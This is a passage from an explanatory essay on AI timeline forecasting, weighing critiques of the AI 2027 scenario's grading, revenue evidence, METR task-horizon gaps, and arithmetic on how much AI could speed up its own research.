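Critics often object that these methods extrapolate test scores to draw conclusions about work. The newsletter Second Thoughts made this point about the 65% grade for *AI 2027*. Most of that grade came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. On uplift, the measure closest to real work, progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

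Defenders reply that revenue is a test of real use, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion, while *AI 2027* had forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company. This is good evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that they are close to replacing workers, since a company can earn a great deal by giving millions of people a small amount of help.

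The effect on the date depends on whether ability at work grows as fast as benchmark scores. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon in its own work was 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied, a gap of about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, the working-month threshold would move from May 2028 to March 2030. But OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than that, and if this continues, the delay will grow every year.

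Some critics think the third step cannot be done properly. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, commenting on a retrospective about biological anchors, argued that people before the Industrial Revolution would have learned more by asking what it would look like than by guessing when it would happen. Current forecasts use a wide range of definitions, which supports this criticism. But later evidence can at least contradict a forecast for a concrete milestone, such as an automated coder.

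### How much could AI speed up its own development?

Forecast dates before 2030 mostly depend on AI making AI research much faster. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters considered what would happen if AI could do this research. METR commissioned the survey because specialists who accept the same measurements still disagree about what those measurements imply.

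A commenter on Interconnects who expects a rapid speed-up explains the argument in *AI 2027*. Once AI can do all the programming, people working without its help might need about five more years to build AI that can do all the research. If AI makes progress five times as fast, the work would take one year. At the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues estimate for late 2026, it would take about three. The early dates therefore require the speed-up to keep growing, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

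Slower growth in compute would tend to slow AI progress. If half of past progress came from more compute and that growth stopped, training methods would have to improve twice as fast to keep up the old pace. AI can also propose far more experiments than a company has chips to run. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that no company or government deliberately slows development, although they themselves call for a pause.
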